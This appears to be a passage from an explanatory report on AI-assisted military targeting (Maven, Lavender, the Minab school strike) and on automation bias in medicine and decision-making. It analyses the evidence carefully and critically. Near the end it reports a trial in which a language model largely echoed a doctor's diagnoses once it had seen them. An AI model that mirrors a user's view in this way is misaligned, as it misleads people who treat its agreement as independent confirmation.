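Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson, after its developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. In November 2026, Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and after Maven's arrival.

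| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The first two rows and the shares come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those two rows. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

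The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. "About 1 in 7" of 64 strikes is nine, and just over a fifth of 153 is 31. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four. A single strike that killed many people could also change the deaths per strike considerably.

The rise in strikes is too large to be chance, and faster targeting is one possible cause, since Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could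 have increased strikes and civilian deaths without AI.

Shabibi acknowledges these limits. The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI, and he thinks it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The Intercept, a news site, published his analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline has the order of events right, but many readers will take it to mean that AI caused the rise, which the data don't support.

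They also don't support the opposite claim. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but under looser rules the deaths might have risen even more without it. Comparing strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules would be much more informative, but only the Pentagon has the records to do that.

A remark in Manson's book suggests why the military tried Maven early in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. She adds that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there, presumably meaning the risks to the military rather than to the people under the drones.

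### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed allegations about targeting software concern Israel's war in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’* (April 2024), the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers to describe a system that marked people as suspected militants. Elliott (2024) notes in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the allegations mainly concern the first weeks of the war.

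According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many features they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held up to 37,000 names. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources, adds that the training data included some civil defence workers. A program trained on data that labels rescue workers as militants will tend to give other rescue workers high scores too.

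The army allegedly knew that about 10% of the names were errors. Some of the people wrongly named had only a loose connection to a militant group. Officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male, before authorising a bombing, according to a passage of Abraham's article quoted by Longreads (2024). One officer said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

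#### What the numbers imply

If the 10% applies to the whole list, the number of mistaken names is:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The number of people on the list is not a death toll, because the army didn't attack everyone on it and an attack on one person could also kill relatives and neighbours. The 90% figure must mean that about nine in ten of the people marked were militants by the army's own standard. It can't mean that Lavender sorted 90% of Gaza's whole population correctly, because the territory had more than two million people, and wrongly flagging 10% of them would have put over 200,000 on the list. If the figure is right, Lavender wrongly marked fewer than one in 500 of the other residents, which is a low error rate but would still have put thousands of people in danger.

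Checking the whole list at the reported pace would have taken very little time:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

A single officer could do that in about 26 eight-hour days. Ten minutes per name would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 such days for a team of 20. That is a lot of work during a war, but it is possible for an army. The officer who described the 20 seconds said he handled dozens of targets a day. Even 60 would have taken him only 20 minutes, so the length of the list doesn't fully explain such short checks. According to Fortune, the officers also gave another reason, that most people on the list were of low importance.

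What reviewers check matters as much as how long they spend on it. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male teacher whom the software has misidentified as a fighter. If half of the 3,700 errors were women, a perfect check of sex would still leave 1,850 wrongly identified men on the list.

#### The army's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to *The Guardian*. It said it used no AI system that identified militants or tried to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers could attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures called for a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm each time. According to UPI (2024), an army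 spokesman defended Lavender a few days later as a way to collect and analyse information before operations.

The army's statement is partly compatible with what the officers said. A database can also rank people, and an army's rules can require independent checks that its officers don't carry out. But the army also denied having a program that tries to predict who is a militant, which contradicts the officers' account of a program that scores people by their similarity to known militants.

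Six people with direct experience are better evidence than one anonymous source, especially when some of them described their own conduct in unflattering terms. But the same journalist reported all six accounts, and no outsider has examined the system. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the army gives access to the system. The 10% figure is particularly uncertain because it depends on how the army decided who counted as a militant.

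#### The Gospel, and the part played by policy

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets rather than people. It reportedly generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it a "mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. The Israeli army has been more open about this kind of software, acknowledging in November 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. No comparable error rate for the Gospel is public.

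Abraham also described a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people on the list and alerted the army when they came home. He told Democracy Now! that this tracking and an extremely permissive bombing policy had wiped out whole families. The army denies having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

If Abraham's account is right, much of the harm would have occurred even if Lavender's list had contained no errors. A correctly identified militant at home at night is still with his family, and a commander who bombs the house has accepted their deaths. Lavender could still have added to the harm by supplying far more names than analysts could have found by hand, and therefore more houses to bomb under a permissive policy.

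No public record of a death appears to include all three of the person's Lavender score, the reason it was wrong and the officer's check. The testimony makes it likely that Lavender contributed to some civilian deaths, but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

### Could AI reduce civilian deaths?

Supporters of targeting software point out that people make these mistakes too. Tired analysts overlook things, and no team can watch every drone feed or read every intercepted message. Retired general Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. If software finds a target in a minute instead of an hour, analysts could spend the time saved looking for civilians. The software could also warn them that a building on the target list is a school or that a crowd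 has gathered nearby.

This argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether an army uses the time saved to check the same number of targets more carefully or to attack more targets. RUSI accepts that AI could refine targeting, but finds that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. The American aim of 1,000 decisions an hour also suggests an emphasis on volume, though some of those decisions would be to hold fire.

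There is little evidence that AI targeting leads to fewer deaths. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply includes no figures. The exercises Probasco describes show that a small team can work as fast as a very large one. The general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, so the main evidence of its success doesn't measure civilian harm. Maven was also less accurate than human analysts in 2024 (60% against 84%), although the two together may well do better than analysts alone.

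Armed forces could test the claim without risking lives. They have files on past strikes that killed civilians by mistake and on strikes that hit only the intended target. They could give the original intelligence from both kinds of strike to two groups of analysts who don't know the outcomes, one with the software and one without. They could then compare how many mistaken strikes and how many justified ones each group rejects.

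## Was AI to blame for the strike on the Minab school?

The mistake behind the strike was probably about ten years old. US military databases still listed the building as part of an Iranian naval base long after it had become a primary school, and no public evidence shows that an AI system introduced that error. AI may have contributed in other ways, by speeding up the campaign or by making an old record look more reliable than it was. In March 2026, officials who knew about the Pentagon's investigation thought new technology was an unlikely cause. By September, officials described heavy reliance on AI as one failure among several.

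### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") school was in Minab, a city in southern Iran about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. Its building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) studied satellite images and found that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers beside it disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. *The Washington Post*, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reported that a wall separated the school from the base by 2015 at the latest.

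The school kept some ties to the Guard. It was one of more than 30 schools with the same name for children whose families were close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to an AP investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some pupils were the children of officers on the base, and others came from the city. Such ties don't make a school a military target, and this one was easy to find. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's public website.

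### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and staff at the Minab school decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closed. One father told a neighbour, who told AP, that he had collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was coming. About ten minutes after he left, he heard the explosions.

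Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45, with 170 to 264 pupils in the building. It describes three missiles. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the children to a prayer room, which the second hit. If that is right, someone might have had time to look at the damage and stop the attack, but AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school.

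The weapon was almost certainly an American Tomahawk cruise missile. *The New York Times* verified a video of a Tomahawk striking the base next door, and no other country in the war is known to use them. The missile also seems to have hit its intended target, so the error was in the choice of building. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school and 12 other structures in the compound. Polskie Radio reported that Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on protecting civilians, called the strikes "perfectly precise" and thought misidentification was the most likely explanation. In September a UN fact-finding mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

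The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran in March and still said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, came closer to an admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### How many people died

Airwars has the best-documented count because its researchers identified victims by name. They named 157 of the dead, of whom 123 were children, all aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 staff members, one of them pregnant, and five parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars estimates that the strike killed between 157 and 168 people in total and injured between 95 and 111.

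The UN mission's figure seems to be slightly lower. It attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives the same number. The newsletter *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) appears to attribute a count of 157 deaths, including 123 children, to the mission, but AP attributes those exact numbers to Airwars. The newsletter also repeats a breakdown by the Minab prosecutor, in which the categories add up to one fewer than the stated total.

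| Who counted | Deaths at the school | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Local doctors, on the day | At least 108 | A resident's account; the doctors expected the number to rise |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and two others |
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 children |
| UN mission | At least 156 | Mostly children |
| Airwars | 157–168 | 157 identified by name |
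| Iranian state media | 168 | Mostly children |
| Iranian officials, by 11 March | At least 175 | Mostly children |

Iran's government had a reason to report a high death toll. Its football team arrived at the World Cup wearing pins marked "#168", and its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". But 168 is within Airwars' range, and every count that separates children from adults includes at least 120 dead children.

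### The record that nobody corrected

The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies the US military with records of possible targets. People briefed on the investigation told *The New York Times* that the agency had sent Central Command a record that coded the school building as a military target. Officers there then used the agency's data to create the missile's coordinates.

Accounts differ on what kind of target the record described. Newser, summarising reports from several newspapers, writes that the military had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot. Other accounts describe a naval or Revolutionary Guard facility. If "factory" is correct, the record may have been wrong even before the school opened.

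At least one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people developing targets did not know.

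The main database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The *Times* also found that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, Congress's audit office warned of long-standing problems with the system.

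Old data is only part of the explanation, though. According to The Decoder, *The New York Times* reported that the military had used seven-year-old images of the site. Those would date from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, and the analyst had recognised the change by then. The images were therefore probably recent enough to correct the outdated label.

The military also had time to check the target. Fixed sites such as the base are "deliberate" targets, which planners choose in advance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the compound was probably on a list the US had built over decades, which military lawyers could review. Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If the DIA's record was old, intelligence officers were supposed to update it with imagery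 from another agency.

An optional procedure, target vetting, also checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it did the vetting.

### How the explanation changed

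People suspected AI almost immediately. The Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and *The Washington Post* reported in early March that the military was using Maven with Claude built in. Polskie Radio, citing that report, said it was unclear whether the software had helped choose this target. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking about the use of AI in the campaign.

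On 11 March, *The New York Times* reported that investigators had looked into AI models and other data-processing programs. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that human error probably caused the strike. *The Times* also reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets.

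These findings came less than two weeks after the strike, when investigators did not yet know how the old record had reached Central Command or whether the DIA had newer information. They had reason to doubt that an AI model had invented the target, but they knew too little to rule out that software had affected how people handled it.

A week later Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor, went further and concluded that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong". His sources, who included former military officials, knew how target lists are made and knew about parts of the campaign. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile the lists. But he reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a computer review of this site, so the role of software was still partly unknown.

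In July CNN reported that commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date, according to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an interest in the story, though it was relaying an American report. If the warnings covered the school's record, a program had given a useful warning and people had overruled it. If they were general notices attached to thousands of old records, officers may have learned to ignore them.

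Bloomberg's account in September gave AI a larger role. According to the summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the investigation described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (Press TV, 2026) adds that officials had known within hours that the US was responsible.

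The March and September accounts are compatible. In March, officials were discussing where the mistake came from. Heavy reliance on AI could explain why nobody caught it, even if a person made it. But heavy reliance could mean that Maven suggested the building, that staff accepted whatever Maven displayed, or only that they used it for nearly everything.

The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. The department began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. By mid-October the report had been nearly finished for months, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would stay private until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest,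 according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The report does not appear to have come out since, and until it does, every account of what happened inside the military depends largely on anonymous sources.

### Would the strike have happened without AI?

The suspicion that Claude chose the school has the least support. The building was labelled military because it had been part of the base, a use that ended by 2016, years before Claude existed. The DIA supplied the label and officers created the coordinates. If Claude summarised documents about the site, it may have missed a chance to correct the label, but the building would have been on the list without Claude.

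Maven could have played a larger part in the strike. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if the school was one of them, planners would probably have attacked the building at some point without the suggestion, because they still had the old record and the Guard's navy was among their top targets.

But the timing greatly affected the number of deaths. Teachers were already sending children home when the missiles hit, and the national order to close schools went out at 10:15. A strike that evening or the next day would probably have destroyed an almost empty building. If faster software led to the school being hit in the first wave of attacks instead of a later one, it contributed to the children's deaths without making any error about the building.

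There is no public evidence that this happened. The base was a fixed, high-priority target that the US had probably kept on file for years, so planners could have included it in the opening attack without AI. To find out, an investigator would need a record of the order in which planners intended to strike these targets before Maven ranked them, and such a record may not exist.

A related argument is that the software left too little time for checking. Albergotti writes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, but he is describing the platform in general, not the work on this site. A rough calculation also suggests that time was not the main obstacle. Suppose an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each target with a recent satellite image and a public map:

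1,000 targets × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours

Twenty analysts could do that in a little over eight hours each. Some sites would take much longer, and the military hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. But many of the targets were fixed sites that staff could have checked before the war. Such checks were still possible with fast software, though its speed may have encouraged commanders to skip them.

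It is harder to judge whether people trusted Maven too much. Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the DIA's old codes without checking them, it may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is plausible, because an officer who might doubt an old entry in a 1980s database could assume it was current when it appeared on a modern map among live data.

Officers have made the same mistake without any such map. In 1999 the CIA gave the US military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. In Minab, too, staff may have trusted the intelligence agency behind the record rather than the program that displayed it. The interviews could help clarify this, especially if the investigators asked whether Maven showed the record's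 age and whether anyone had opened the underlying images.

Based on the public evidence, the strike would probably have happened without AI, though perhaps at a time when the school was not full. That conclusion would change with proof that Maven had moved the target up the list, or had hidden the record's age from a reviewer who would otherwise have checked it.

### Could AI have caught the mistake?

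Unlike the early critics, Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can search far more material than a team of analysts can. A closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search might have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The argument is strong for a search of public sources, but weaker for image comparison. Under the usual practice Albergotti describes, reviewers send a site for computer vision analysis only if they notice something odd, so the analysis can't catch a mistake that nobody suspects.

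What change-detection software would have found also depends on which images it compared. Between 2012 and 2026, it should have flagged the new wall, the missing watchtowers and the sports field. If the earlier image was from 2019, it might have found little to report, because the building was already a school by then. The software would have had to recognise it as one.

A program that compared every target with public maps would avoid that problem. It would need to match locations rather than names, since more than 30 schools were called Shajareh Tayyebeh. It would also raise false alarms, but a false alarm does little harm when the target is a fixed building and the war hasn't started. If the program flagged one in 20 of 3,000 targets, analysts would have 150 to check, which would take 75 hours at half an hour each.

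Whether the lack of such a program counts as a failure of AI depends on what Maven is compared with, as it does for a chatbot that doesn't help a suicidal user. Maven may have made little difference to the choice of target compared with having no software at all, but it failed compared with a version that checked for schools. Even without that check, the military had other ways to find this school, including its own analyst's note.

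### The case against the institution

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, published by the legal site Lawfare, law professor Crootof (2026) argues that the debate about Claude overlooks the real fault, a poor process for selecting targets. She accepts that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI can spread the effects of bad data quickly, but she thinks the Pentagon would keep making such mistakes with or without AI.

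Her evidence includes two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after the military misidentified them. Researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. In 2022 the Pentagon responded to this record with a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that Hegseth's Pentagon then scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions.

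Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told AP that Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected places. A former Pentagon official also blamed the bombing on the staff cuts and on Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

The cuts may well have contributed, but the mistake began before them. The building had been a school for at least nine years when Hegseth took over in 2025, and the analyst's 2019 note had already gone unseen under two presidents. Bryant himself said it was well known during his time at the Pentagon that the no-strike list was out of date. A fully staffed office would have been more likely to add the school to the list before February 2026, but nobody can tell whether it would have done so.

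Retired general Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, also blames neglect that began long before the war. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, he said, and as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for the work. The unread note and the ageing database support his view, though it may be a convenient one for someone who helped to build Maven.

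Crootof is right that removing AI would not have corrected the record, but the evidence doesn't require the choice her title offers. The Pentagon decided what Maven should do, how much staff should rely on it, and which checks to run. If Maven made the strike more likely, the Pentagon would also be at fault.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command responded to the strike by using more AI. Together with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, it made dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command also added more public information to the process and tightened its rules for reviewing and updating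 planned targets before it authorises a strike.

These changes address the mistake fairly directly. A search of public sources could have found the school's website, and a rule requiring recent images might have led someone to notice the playground. The changes also suggest that Maven did less of this checking before the strike, but they don't show that Maven caused the error.

There seem to be no public figures on how well the new checks work. Central Command could run them on the target list from February and count how many schools, clinics and homes they find and how many they miss. It could also include sites that analysts have confirmed as military, to measure false alarms.

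Officials say that Maven doesn't choose or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike. Maven also can't correct the military's official intelligence databases. If it flags another school, an analyst still has to get the warning into the official record, and that didn't happen with the 2019 note.

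## Why do human checks so often miss the error?

In most of these cases, a person had a chance to stop the harm. An officer approved the strike in Minab, and William Hickman looked at his mushrooms before he ate them. One reason such checks fail is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

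Automation bias can lead a person either to act on a wrong recommendation, as Hickman did when an app identified his mushrooms as giant puffballs, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an older explanation by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced over-reliance on automation to the way people divide their attention. Someone who thinks the software is monitoring one thing will look at another, which is usually sensible.

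### Acting on a wrong recommendation

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the screen showed a category that supposedly came from an AI system. This category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes in the table come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

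| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even radiologists with more than 15 years of practice on average got over half of the second group wrong. The size of the drop needs some caution because the table has no scores for radiologists working without AI, and the right suggestions probably raised the first set of scores. The AI was also simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 was high.

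*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study in which experience gave more protection against software errors. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On some scans, the software had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the software, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

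There are fewer experiments on military decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, try to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. Participants practiced for five rounds with feedback, then played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

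Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. This understates the influence of the advice, because nobody has a reason to switch when the advice agrees with them. If half the recommendations were wrong, about half would have contradicted the participant's first answer, so participants may have switched in up to 46% of disagreements.

A little knowledge of AI seems to have made people more willing to follow its advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for participants with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often (more than 25% of the time) than those with perfect scores (18%).

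But participants followed a well-tested human analyst most often. Even those with perfect practice scores did so about 24% of the time. People therefore defer to trusted humans as well as to machines, which fits the possibility that staff in the Minab case trusted the agency behind the record more than Maven. The participants were members of the public playing a game, and the switching rates include both good and bad changes. A trained crew might resist bad advice better, although the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system.

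### Failing to act when no alarm sounds

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these without the tool but only 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers' gaze paused slightly less often on these images in the second round, so they may have searched them less thoroughly.

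The tool's false alarms did less damage. Among cancer-free cases that the tool had wrongly marked, the share that readers cleared rose from 21% to 39%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise developers to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false alarm. But the readers raised fewer concerns about both groups of images in the second round, so they may simply have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious.

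AI can also direct radiologists' attention to the right places. The Radiological Society of North America reported a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI than without it, and spent more time on areas that contained real lesions. Such a tool can improve radiologists' average accuracy and still make them worse at finding the cancers it misses.

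Central Command's changes to Maven could create the same problem. Now that the platform can flag inconsistent intelligence, an officer may take the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong with the target.

### Relying on language models

A forager who can't identify a mushroom can leave it in the ground. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI weakens this restraint. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

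In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a later one, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut correct answers from 28% to 10%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right. But even with reminders of the stakes before every question, they declined to answer only 8% of the time when they could consult AI, compared with 41% without it. They might have been more careful if a mistake could have seriously injured them.

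Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all of it came from those three cases, the errors lowered the average score on each by about 28 points.

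Citations seem to help people check an answer, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor had been right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought one did. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so some doctors may have found a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

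#### Do warnings help?

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses each. After choosing one, the students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Some also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. Few followed the advice even without the notice, so a warning had little trust to reduce. It might have more effect on people who trust the chatbot completely.

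*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing a warning they see every time, or may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. A research review from June 2026 also found that warning labels may be a weak safeguard, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026).

Warnings about a particular answer look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher.

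The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Other models may also catch a planted error more easily than a natural one. If the models share a mistake, as Quesma's eight models did over the supposed shiitake, the light will probably still be green.

### What makes a check real

A check can catch errors reliably only if the reviewer has independent information, enough time, the power to refuse and feedback on past mistakes.

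Suppose software wrongly labels ten buildings as military. A reviewer who looks at new images and catches 80% of the errors lets two through. A reviewer who sees only the record that the software used may approve all ten, however careful they are. People also defer more to software when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review adds that explanations from the software don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

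The order of the two opinions also matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a safer routine in which the radiologist reads the image and writes down an impression before seeing the AI's. The AI also needs to form its opinion before seeing the doctor's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial in which a language model was told to analyse each case independently of the doctor. All three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis in 3% of sampled cases when the model went first, and in 48% when the doctor went first and the answer was already in the conversation. When the model has already seen the doctor's diagnoses, its agreement is much weaker support for them than it appears.

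The time available is simple to work out. If 20 people review 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, each target gets:

20 × 8 × 60 minutes / 1,000 = 9.6 minutes

This is almost 29 times the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets, but it allows for no breaks and only one reviewer per target. If 50 difficult targets took two hours each, the other 950 would get less than four minutes each.

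More time may not help a checker who has no new information to examine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, though the pressure seemed to make the errors larger.

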